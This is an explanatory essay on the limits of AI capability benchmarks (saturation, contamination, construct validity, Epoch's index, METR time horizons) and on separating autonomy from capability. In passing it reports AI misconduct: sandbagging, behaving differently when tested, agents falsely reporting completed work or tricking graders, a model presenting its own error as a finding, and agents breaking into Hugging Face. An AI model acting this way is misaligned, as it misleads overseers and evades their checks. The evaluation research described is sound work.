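# Why AI capability evaluations are becoming insufficient, and whether frameworks for autonomy can replace them

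## What capability evaluations measure and what autonomy means

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. The system attempts a set of tasks, and its score is usually the share it completes. A benchmark is a test whose tasks and scoring rule stay fixed so that people can compare systems. Companies and governments rely partly on such tests in decisions about releasing models, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments.

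Many AI systems now work as agents, which are models with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that let them take actions over many steps. Some researchers think people need to know how far an agent acts without involving its user, which a capability score leaves out. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, call this the agent's autonomy and argue that evaluators should measure it separately from capability.

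### How testers build an evaluation

Coding gives the clearest example. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in 2024. Each problem is an issue that someone reported in a public software project and a programmer later fixed. The model receives the original report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of tests used for scoring. One set fails on the old code and passes only if the fix works, and the other checks that nothing else broke. The model is shown neither set, and a problem counts as solved only if every test passes. A score of 80% means that 400 of the 500 fixes passed.

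Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* names the parts of an evaluation. Each attempt at a task is a trial. A grader judges the attempt, and can be a program, a person, or another AI model with a marking guide. The grader can look at the transcript, which is the record of everything the agent did, or at the outcome, which is the state of things afterwards. The difference matters because an agent may report that it has booked a flight when it hasn't, and the only way to be sure is to check the database for a reservation.

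Testers run several trials per task because the same model can succeed once and fail the next time. The results can then be accurately reported in more than one way. An agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts will succeed at least once in three trials about 98% of the time, and in all three about 42% of the time.

The scaffold, which outsiders notice least, is the software around the model that gives it tools and runs it step by step. Many engineers call it a harness. As Anthropic points out, a score reflects both the model and the scaffold, so the same model may do better or worse in a different scaffold. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), excludes agents because testing them raises extra problems of method, including scaffold design, the agent's reliability and the set-up of the sandbox, the sealed-off computer in which the test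 runs.

### From a score to a prediction

Evaluators use a model's score on 500 old software faults as evidence for a claim about a wider capability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks this reasoning into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. In the benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a grade-school word problem, the metric is an exact match with the right answer, and the claim is that a model with a high score can reason mathematically. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that most AI researchers report results as if the score and the capability were the same thing.

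Outside research, people tend to treat a test result as a prediction of what the system will or won't do in use. Failures support such predictions much less well than passes do. If the test was sound, a pass shows that the system can do the task under those conditions, whereas a failure may mean only that the scaffold was poor or the test faulty. Anthropic warns that when the strongest models fail a task on every one of many trials, the task itself is most often broken. Models also sometimes do worse in a test than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging and have observed in experiments. Yet safety decisions often rely on failures, as when a developer releases a model because it could not carry out some dangerous task.

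A benchmark is saturated when the leading systems score so high that it no longer separates them. If the five best models all score between 96% and 97% on a test of 200 questions, two questions separate the first from the fifth, and a second run could reverse the order. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) uses the term only when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and also close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. It calls bunching at a low score stagnation, because a better model may still pull ahead. The paper adds that saturation is not always a problem, since on a valid benchmark it can mean that models have solved the task.

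Contamination occurs when test material gets into a model's training data. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 the ID of one SWE-bench Verified problem and a fragment of its description, the model reproduced the human programmer's fix. A high score from a contaminated model reflects both skill and memory, in unknown proportions.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim it measures. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. BBQ-accuracy is labelled a bias test, but it ranked the models more like the reasoning tests did than like the other bias tests did. This is a problem because it is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a commercial model. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks and found that just over half came with any evidence of construct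 validity, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

### The evaluation gap

According to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues, a system's results in pre-release tests do not reliably show how useful or dangerous it will be once people use it. The Report calls this the "evaluation gap". The Report is as close to an official statement as the field has. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and over 30 countries and international bodies nominated its advisory panel. It covers evidence from before December 2025 and recommends no policy.

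On this account, part of the gap comes from poor construct validity. Multiple-choice questions, for instance, let models reach right answers by shortcuts. But scores also diverge from behaviour when the test looks sound. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers trained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Testers also cannot foresee every use. Some safety training failed when users put a harmful request in the past tense.

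Tests tend to overstate how useful a model is. In another of the cited studies, an agent wrote code that worked, but people still had to do significant work on its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. But tests can understate how dangerous a model is, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently in the two. Lowering every score by a fixed amount therefore would not correct for the gap between test results and real use.

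Benchmarks still have value despite these limits, and official bodies treat them as useful. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency about its draft guidance, acknowledges that automated benchmarks "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives" but recommends better ways to run them. Benchmarks suit organisations short of time, expertise or resources. Outsiders can also rerun a public benchmark and check the result, which they cannot do with most impressions of how an agent behaves at work.

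### A person in the loop

Most capability evaluations don't involve real users. Anthropic's guide covers automated tests that developers run without them, and when the task involves conversation, a second AI model often plays the customer. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) excludes from its definition studies that measure a system's effects in real settings, usually with human subjects, and classifies them as impact evaluations.

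This division of labour is reasonable until the system is interactive, meaning that its course depends on a person's replies as well as its own output. For example, a coding agent proposes a plan, the user strikes out a step, and the agent carries on from there and later stops to ask for a password. A test of the result measures their joint work, including how well the agent chooses its questions and whether the person notices a mistake. The model's own accuracy is a poor guide to this. Bengio and colleagues cite one study in which the model's accuracy did not reliably predict how well people and AI performed together, and another in which AI tools of the time slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex tasks, although the programmers believed they were working faster.

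An agent that fails a test may also need only a little help to succeed, which a pass-or-fail score doesn't show. Feng and colleagues imagine one agent that earns money entirely by itself and another that needs a user's approval along the way. In a test without a user, only the first succeeds. With a user who clicks "yes", both earn the money and pose similar risks.

### Three meanings of autonomy

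Autonomy is the extent to which an agent operates without its user's involvement. This covers at least three separate facts about an agent. Suppose a company uses a coding agent and never changes its model.

- In a sandbox, with nobody to ask, the agent repairs a fault from start to finish. This is its **unaided capability**: what it could complete with no human help.
- The company's settings let it read and edit files freely, but it must ask before it sends any code to the live product. This is its **granted autonomy**: what its design, permissions and user allow it to do without asking.
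- One programmer hands it a long job and goes to a meeting. A colleague hands it small jobs and corrects it every few minutes. This is its **exercised autonomy**, how far it in fact acts without human involvement when people use it, and it differs between the two desks.

The company could withdraw a permission without changing the model's capability. Either one can exceed the other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) contrasts a system that has broad permissions but performs poorly on long tasks with a highly capable one under close supervision. Because of this mismatch, *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes two scales, one for what an agent can do and one for what it may do. The first informs the second but does not determine it. How much autonomy an agent exercises in practice is separate from both. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a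 study of how people work with its agents, concludes that existing models are capable of more autonomy than they exercise.

Writers use "autonomy" to mean different ones of these. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) follows the OECD in describing autonomy as an *ability* to operate independently of human intervention, which is closest to unaided capability. Feng and colleagues define it as the extent to which developers *design* an agent to operate without its user, which is granted autonomy. They grade it by the role left to the user, from operator down to observer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines it by how independently an agent *acts*, which sounds like exercised autonomy. Showing that an agent is "highly autonomous" would therefore take different measurements under each definition.

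Agency, a different property from all of these, is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. For an AI agent, it depends largely on the tools it can use. Feng and colleagues distinguish agency from autonomy with two examples. One agent can use only a calculator but runs in the background all day, processing large volumes of sums unsupervised, so it has low agency and high autonomy. Another has many tools but keeps stopping to ask its user what to do next, so it has higher agency and lower autonomy. A developer can therefore make an agent safer by removing tools or by making it ask more often, and can decide on each separately.

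### The argument for describing autonomy

The case for turning from capability to autonomy comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Scores on capability evaluations stop separating the leading systems.
2. Those scores do not predict how a system behaves in open-ended use.
3. The risk from a system depends on what it does unsupervised.
4. Therefore, evaluation should describe autonomy.

Premise 1 is empirical, and the evidence for it is good but limited. Akhtar and colleagues found saturation in nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they examined, but testers can respond to saturation in particular benchmarks by writing harder ones or by changing the scale, for example to the length of the tasks an agent can complete, measured by how long they take humans. Premise 2 is also empirical, and the problem it describes is harder to fix. However, the *International AI Safety Report* supports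 only a careful version of this premise, that scores do not *reliably* predict behaviour. A score may still predict some behaviour, and how much has to be assessed for each test.

Premise 3 is only partly empirical. Researchers can count the harm that agents do with and without supervision, but the premise also reflects a choice about which risks to care about. It is too simple as well, because the calculator agent runs unsupervised and threatens nobody. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* ties safety to the actions available to a system and the consequences of error, so agency matters too. Nor does supervision protect against a supervisor who intends harm. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. A person with that aim would approve every step. Assessing this kind of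 risk requires testing what the model can do, and its autonomy hardly matters.

The conclusion is a recommendation, so observations alone cannot establish it. It also needs an unlisted premise, that evaluators can measure autonomy with better construct validity than the scores they are unhappy with. There is some reason to doubt this, because most evaluations of autonomy so far rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents*, and any framework that does so shares their faults. Feng and colleagues want evaluators to measure autonomy and capability separately, rather than replace one with the other, and that position holds even if premise 2 is only partly true.

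## Saturated benchmarks and the work they do not predict

The research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest level of its FrontierMath mathematics benchmark, in July 2025. The best model at the time solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no earlier AI had solved. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

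Fourteen months is a short time for a benchmark to last, but not an extraordinary one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under human direction, says that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. On the day Tier 4 saturated, GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3, according to Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers.

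### What a nearly perfect score shows

The Tier 4 result is still strong evidence that GPT-6 Astra can solve very hard mathematics problems of this kind. Testers can also still use Tier 4 to rank weaker models or to catch a fault in a new one. If GPT-6 Astra's successor scored 80%, for example, its developers would have reason to look for a fault.

Testers can no longer use Tier 4 to see improvement among the best models, because only 2.4 percentage points are left to gain. A slightly better model and a vastly better one would get almost the same score, and flat scores from now on would not mean that progress had stopped. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model has already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Tier 4 cannot distinguish a model that can do this from one that can only solve Tier 4 problems.

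Akhtar and colleagues use a stricter definition, which counts a benchmark as saturated only if the other leading models are level with the one near the ceiling. That requirement matters for judging which company is ahead, but not for measuring how much the best model has improved.

### One number from many benchmarks

To compare models across subjects, Epoch merges about 50 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. A plain average would mislead, because most models have taken only a minority of the tests, and a model that had taken only easy ones would look too good. Epoch therefore estimates the difficulty of the tests and the capability of the models together. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, an essay on what such measures can mean, gives the formula:

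score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. If α is 1, a model scores 27% when its capability is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, 50% when the two are equal, 73% when its capability is one unit above, and 88% when it is two units above.

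Epoch estimates C, D and α by finding the values that most closely reproduce all the scores in the table. Two models can then get comparable numbers without having taken the same tests, as long as scores from enough other models link those tests.

The index's zero point and unit are arbitrary. An early version gave GPT-5 a 2.7, and the present version gives it 150. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* says that scores from this method "lack a real-world anchor", and tries to supply one by adding human results.

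Two models can tie on the index and still have very different strengths. If a coding benchmark and a law benchmark have the same difficulty and the same α, the formula gives a model that scores 88% in coding and 12% in law the same capability as one that scores 50% in both. A software company should choose the first model, and a law firm the second.

Real models differ in the same way, but by less. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) puts GPT-6 Astra ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's whole index, by 166 to 164, but behind it on the software engineering benchmarks, by 164 to 167. Epoch can find such differences by splitting the index into subjects, but only for abilities that at least one of the benchmarks tests.

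### Epoch's test on its own work

In November 2026 Epoch gave six models tasks from its own office and graded the results by hand. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that no model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were the two strongest models on the index and roughly tied there, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the office tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

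The grading rubric lists what Epoch would look for if a member of staff had done the work, and a model's score is the share of items its output meets. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an October round of the same series, in which Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. That round had 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

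Hong and colleagues point out that models scoring 65% may have met the easier items. The score therefore does not mean that they are two-thirds of the way to doing the job. GPT-6 Astra, for example, could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments. In one pilot experiment, it set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what those models could do, and a reader who saw only the write-up might well have believed it.

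The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement. Even with many examples of Epoch's graphics, Fable 5.1 produced a chart cluttered with too much information. In November, Hong found that models doing research tasks reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a problem for using models to check themselves. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

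Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026 put GPT-6 Astra at 169 on the index and Fable 5.2 at 174, and GPT-6.2 Astra then roughly matched Fable 5.2. OpenAI's model therefore gained about five index points between the two rounds, but its average on the office tasks stayed at about 65%. Anthropic's average rose from about 65% to 82%. This suggests that, if the tasks in the two rounds were comparable, the index predicted an improvement for both companies but Epoch's graders saw one only for Anthropic.

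These results support only cautious conclusions. On a set of 11 tasks, a model that failed completely on two tasks that its rival did perfectly would fall 18 points behind, so a 17-point gap could come from very few tasks. The finding that no model met the standard on any task also partly reflects how Epoch chooses tasks. It had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch drops each task once a model can do it, only tasks that models fail will remain.

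Other tests based on real work rank the models differently. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, though Kan, Megalaa and colleagues judged it bad at software engineering. Epoch's office is therefore a better guide than the index to whether Epoch can hand over some of its own work, but not a better measure of general ability. An employer with different work would need a different test.

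### What common benchmarks leave out

The usual tests hardly cover some abilities. The European Union AI Act's Code of Practice for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models lists capabilities and tendencies that bear on large-scale risks. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) counted how many benchmark questions test each of them.

They chose five benchmarks from those that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google cite in their public documents, and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert-written questions. The six together contain 194,955 questions, of which 115,700 come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. There were too many to label by hand, so an AI model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, labeled each question with one or more capabilities or tendencies that it tests.

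Five questions tested autonomy, and none tested the ability to evade human oversight, self-replicate or carry out AI research. By contrast, 104,640 counted as tests of a model's tendency to hallucinate (present false information as fact).

| What the question tests | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Long-horizon planning | 851 |
| Use of tools, including computers | 191 |
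| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |

Even the large question counts overstate what the benchmarks measure. Most of the hallucination questions are MMLU exam questions, which count because a wrong answer is a false statement. Prandi and colleagues also found 813 questions on misalignment with human intent, but most of these are philosophy exam questions about ethical theories, and a model can answer them correctly while still ignoring instructions.

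The count of five is reliable only as an order of magnitude. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions, and Gemini-2.5-Flash agreed with them better than two other models did. On capabilities, its Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, was 0.75, and it found 76% of the labels the experts had assigned. But if only about five questions in 194,955 concern autonomy, the sample probably contained none, so the check shows little about how well the model recognises them. The paper is also inconsistent about where the five are, since MMLU has no questions on autonomy according to the text but four according to the table of results.

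The choice of benchmarks is a bigger limitation. Prandi and colleagues excluded coding and mathematics tests because they saw little direct relevance to safety in them. This removed SWE-bench, where the model may act as an agent. The remaining tests were almost entirely questions and answers, which give a model no overseer to evade, so a count of zero was close to inevitable. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies also commission specialised evaluations, often confidential, from outside organisations. Their result therefore supports the narrower claim that regulators can learn almost nothing about these abilities from the public benchmarks companies report most often, not the claim that nobody tests for them.

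The Code describes autonomy as an ability to operate without human oversight, which is unaided capability. Better capability tests could measure that ability, but they would not measure granted or exercised autonomy.

### Order without distance

Lewis argues that even when a test covers the right ability and isn't saturated, its scores establish only which system is better, not by how much. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but a 50% higher score doesn't mean that pupil is 50% better.

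Temperature, by contrast, is measured on an interval scale, which means that its steps are equal. Going from 10°C to 11°C is the same amount of warming as going from 20°C to 21°C, so people can say that one day warmed up twice as fast as another. Claims that AI progress is speeding up, slowing down or making a large leap all assume that capability has such a scale, and Lewis thinks no existing measure provides one.

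The value of an extra percentage point in success rate can vary enormously with the task. Lewis gives the example of an autopilot, where nearly all the value may lie in eliminating the last fraction of a percent of errors, and contrasts it with scientific breakthroughs, where even a low success rate could transform a field. The value also depends on supervision. Over 1,000 jobs, an agent with a 98% success rate fails 20 times, and one with a 99.9% success rate fails once. If a person checks every job, the more reliable agent saves a modest amount of time, but without those checks the company may be unable to use the less reliable one at all.

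The ECI's formula turns percentages into units, but the equal steps between those units come from the choice of a logistic curve rather than from a finding about AI models. On that curve, a rise from 95% to 98% counts for about as much as a rise from 50% to 72%. Lewis notes that a version of the index built on a nearly straight line fits the data about equally well, explaining 86.8% of the variation in scores against 86.4% for the logistic curve. The two versions would space the models differently, and the data give little reason to prefer either.

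This has little effect on the broad picture. Lewis concedes that replacing each model's index score with its rank gives a similar-looking chart, and the two correlate at about 0.97. It matters more for claims about the pace of progress. The index shows AI improving faster from about mid-2024, when developers moved to models that reason at length before answering. At the same time, testers were releasing many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones, and suggests that some of the acceleration may come from giving reasoning tests to reasoning models, but calls this evidence far from conclusive. Epoch compared the index with three other measures and found the acceleration in two of them, though Lewis thinks the same distortion could affect those two.

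Epoch's office scores are open to the same objection. The 17-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 depends on which items the graders put in the rubric, and a different list could double or halve it. A score of 100% does have a practical meaning, however, because Epoch would then be willing to hand the task over. Lewis recommends arguing from concrete facts like this where possible, and regards economic measures as the least bad summary of AI as a whole, because people already care about wages and unemployment in a way they don't care about index points.

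### What benchmarks can still settle

Epoch AI also defends its work in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), which starts from the observation that scores on different benchmarks are highly correlated, even when the subjects seem unrelated. A model that does well in mathematics tends to do well in coding too. The correlation makes a single index possible, and it means a new model's results on a few tests are some guide to its results on others.

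Epoch AI says it does not know what causes the correlation. There may be a general factor, something like IQ in people. Or companies may work hard on every subject before each release, for instance by buying training data for each one. The second explanation would make the correlation fragile, because a company short of money could concentrate on the subjects with famous benchmarks and neglect the rest. Epoch itself raises this possibility for developers who release their models' weights and have fewer resources.

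Several useful questions can be answered by knowing only which models score higher than others. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model (one that anybody can download) scores about the same on cybersecurity as the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. To find that lag, Epoch only has to check when the closed models passed the same score. Stretching or squeezing the scale would not change the answer, so Lewis's objection does not apply. A government deciding how long it has before a dangerous ability becomes freely available would want to know this lag.

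Benchmarks can also reveal that an ability has appeared. Epoch has models play a long strategy board game repeatedly to test whether they learn from experience. So far they have improved little or not at all. Improvement on this test would be an early sign that models can learn during use, and Epoch notes that such models could surpass the abilities their developers measured before release. Epoch also argues that cybersecurity benchmarks were already giving cause for alarm before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

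Epoch goes further and calls trends in the index "very useful" for detecting whether progress has accelerated. Lewis has the stronger argument on this point, at least until Epoch can show that a change in the tests did not produce the change in the trend. The case for benchmarks is still strong for rankings, time lags and the first appearance of an ability.

### The case for harder tests

Testers can respond to saturation by writing harder tests. Sarma and colleagues favour benchmarks with new questions every month, tests that a program generates at the moment of use, and question sets kept under strict access controls, all of which would also help with contamination. Epoch has gone further with FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of problems that mathematicians have not solved, so a model cannot have memorised the answers. Epoch chose them partly because a solution might require what people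 would recognise as a new idea.

Work-based tests can also be made harder by asking for more complete pieces of work. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, and human judges compare the results with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out, and that Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%, which still leaves the benchmark far from saturated. The newer models also had better scaffolds, which may explain some of the rise.

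Harder tests solve saturation for a while, but they have drawbacks. Hand grading is slow, and new tests may be faulty. In October 2026, Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks and could verify only one; it judged three flawed and found too little information about the other four. Each replacement also makes it harder to compare new models with old ones, the problem Lewis describes in the index.

Making a benchmark harder also does not widen the range of abilities it tests. Adding harder tiers to FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, would not have shown that GPT-6 Astra would mistake its own faulty settings for a discovery. Some researchers have changed the scale instead of the questions. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, measures tasks by how long people take to complete them, and the ADeLe project rates the demands of each task. Both try to make scores meaningful outside the tests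 that produced them.

Neither Epoch's office test nor the Remote Labor Index measures how much human help the work would need to become acceptable. Hong and colleagues observe that a person still has to find and fix each mistake in the models' output. Of two reports that each meet 82% of the rubric, one may need five minutes of editing, while the other may rest on a broken experiment and have to be redone.

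## METR's time horizon: measuring tasks by human working time

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) because the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. The measure is a length of time instead of a percentage. METR predicts that an agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours will succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

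Unlike a percentage score, a time horizon has no maximum, so in principle it can keep separating better models from worse ones for as long as testers can find longer tasks. METR's chart of horizons against release dates became famous. The team behind AI 2027, a widely read forecast of very fast AI progress, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit the chart with helping to start the campaign for a slowdown in AI development.

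### From a stopwatch to a curve

METR first times people on each task. Its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes them as contractors from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

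About four people typically attempt each task, according to Nguyen and Fithian. METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it relied on an expert's estimate instead.

The version of the suite that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks. They range from looking up a fact to jobs of more than 20 hours, and a program can score nearly all of them. METR counts a task as long only if it can't easily be split up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

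Next, the agent attempts every task six to eight times, and each attempt either passes or fails. Staff review suspicious passes in case the agent has tricked the scoring program.

METR then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. It uses the same S-shaped function σ as Epoch's index:

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. With base-2 logarithms, β is the effect of one doubling in task length. METR writes the formula with natural logarithms, which changes only the size of β. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely.

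When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is 50%. To find the 80% horizon, take an invented agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the task has to be 2.31 halvings shorter than 16 hours, or about 3.2 hours. The whole curve for this agent looks like this:

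| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% |
| 3.2 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 65% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 35% |
| 64 hours | 23% |

This agent would fail one in five tasks of 3.2 hours, so an employer would be wrong to take "16 hours" to mean that it can take over any job of up to two working days. Some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, according to a January 2026 METR note by one of the original paper's main authors. The curve puts this agent's 98% horizon at about 11 minutes, but that figure is unreliable. By the note's estimate, measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very varied tasks in each band of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero.

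On tasks about as long as its 50% horizon, a model often passes some every time and fails others every time, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it passed about a third on every attempt, failed another third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the data. If attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts should have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were. When an agent fails a task, a second try is therefore less likely to succeed than the 50% figure suggests.

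### Why the horizon does not measure autonomy

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. METR says it does not measure how long current agents can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go what a programmer would build up in steps.

The time horizon thus measures unaided capability, with task difficulty expressed in hours of human work. A company could still make an agent with a 40-hour horizon stop for approval every five minutes. Researchers have to look at usage records to learn how long agents run in practice.

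METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria so that people and agents can be compared fairly. This design tends to leave out the user, and the January note says that none of the tasks involves a conversation with a person over several turns. Its author asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an agent can stand in for an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job without feedback. METR has no tasks that could settle this question, which matters a lot to anyone deciding how much supervision an agent needs.

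Doubling an agent's time horizon may not halve the supervision it needs. According to the note, even if the agent needs a person half as often, it will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take a person longer to fix. Measuring the time saved would require recording how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking results and doing parts of the job themselves.

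The people METR times start each task without knowing the project, like a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who knows the project would finish sooner, so an eight-hour horizon represents less than eight hours of an experienced employee's work.

METR has found similar growth in other fields, but the horizons differ widely. In mathematics they were close to those in software, but on tasks that require a model to look at a screen and operate a computer they were 40 to 100 times shorter. In some fields, human time hardly predicts AI success. OpenAI found no correlation between the price of freelance programming jobs and its models' success on them, although price should roughly track hours of work, and the METR note's author cannot explain why. Nguyen and Fithian cite another study that found only a weak link between human time and AI success across a broad range of economically relevant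 tasks. A horizon from METR's chart is best read as applying to software and related research, and a manager in another field would need a separate measurement.

### Running out of long tasks

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, enlarged the task suite by about a third, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the new suite "nearly saturated".

As agents saturate this measure, their estimated time horizons become less certain rather than bunching up under a ceiling. This is because the 50% point is the task length at which an agent starts to fail as often as it succeeds, and the best agents were reaching that point at lengths for which METR had few tasks. It had none longer than 30 hours. To calculate its margins of error, METR repeatedly resamples its data at random, first the families of similar tasks, then the tasks, then the attempts, and fits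 the curve again each time. When only a handful of long tasks determine the result, leaving out two or three can change it substantially.

At the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The January note reports having "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February. METR first estimated its horizon at 14.5 hours, with an interval reaching 98 hours, according to Natural20's newsletter article *The scariest chart in AI*. That upper bound was more than three times as long as the longest task in the suite.

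On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its calculation that had made all the curves slightly too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In a note later that month, METR tested how much other reasonable choices would change the results, using Opus 4.6 as the main example because it was closest to the upper limit of the task suite.

| How METR analysed Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
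|---|---|
| First published reading | 14.5 hours |
| After the March correction | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| With perfect scores assumed on tasks under 15 minutes | 9 hours |
| Using only tasks that METR had kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |

In the third row, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a short task. This improved the model's record, yet its 50% horizon fell by three hours. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so when a model fails a few of them, the fit has to flatten the whole curve. A flatter curve falls more slowly and crosses 50% at a longer task length, so failures on two-minute tasks can raise a model's predicted success on two-day tasks. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper, which lowers the 50% horizon and nearly doubles the 80% horizon to over two hours.

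The note attributes the fall on private tasks to Opus 4.6 being good at the type of problem found in a few public tasks, which can have a large effect on the result. About 15% of the suite is public, including RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning research tasks. On four of these, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0–50% of its attempts and Opus 4.6 in at least 86%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. The note's explanation seems likely, but it is still a concern, because it means that the choice of a few tasks moved a well-known measure of AI capability by 40%.

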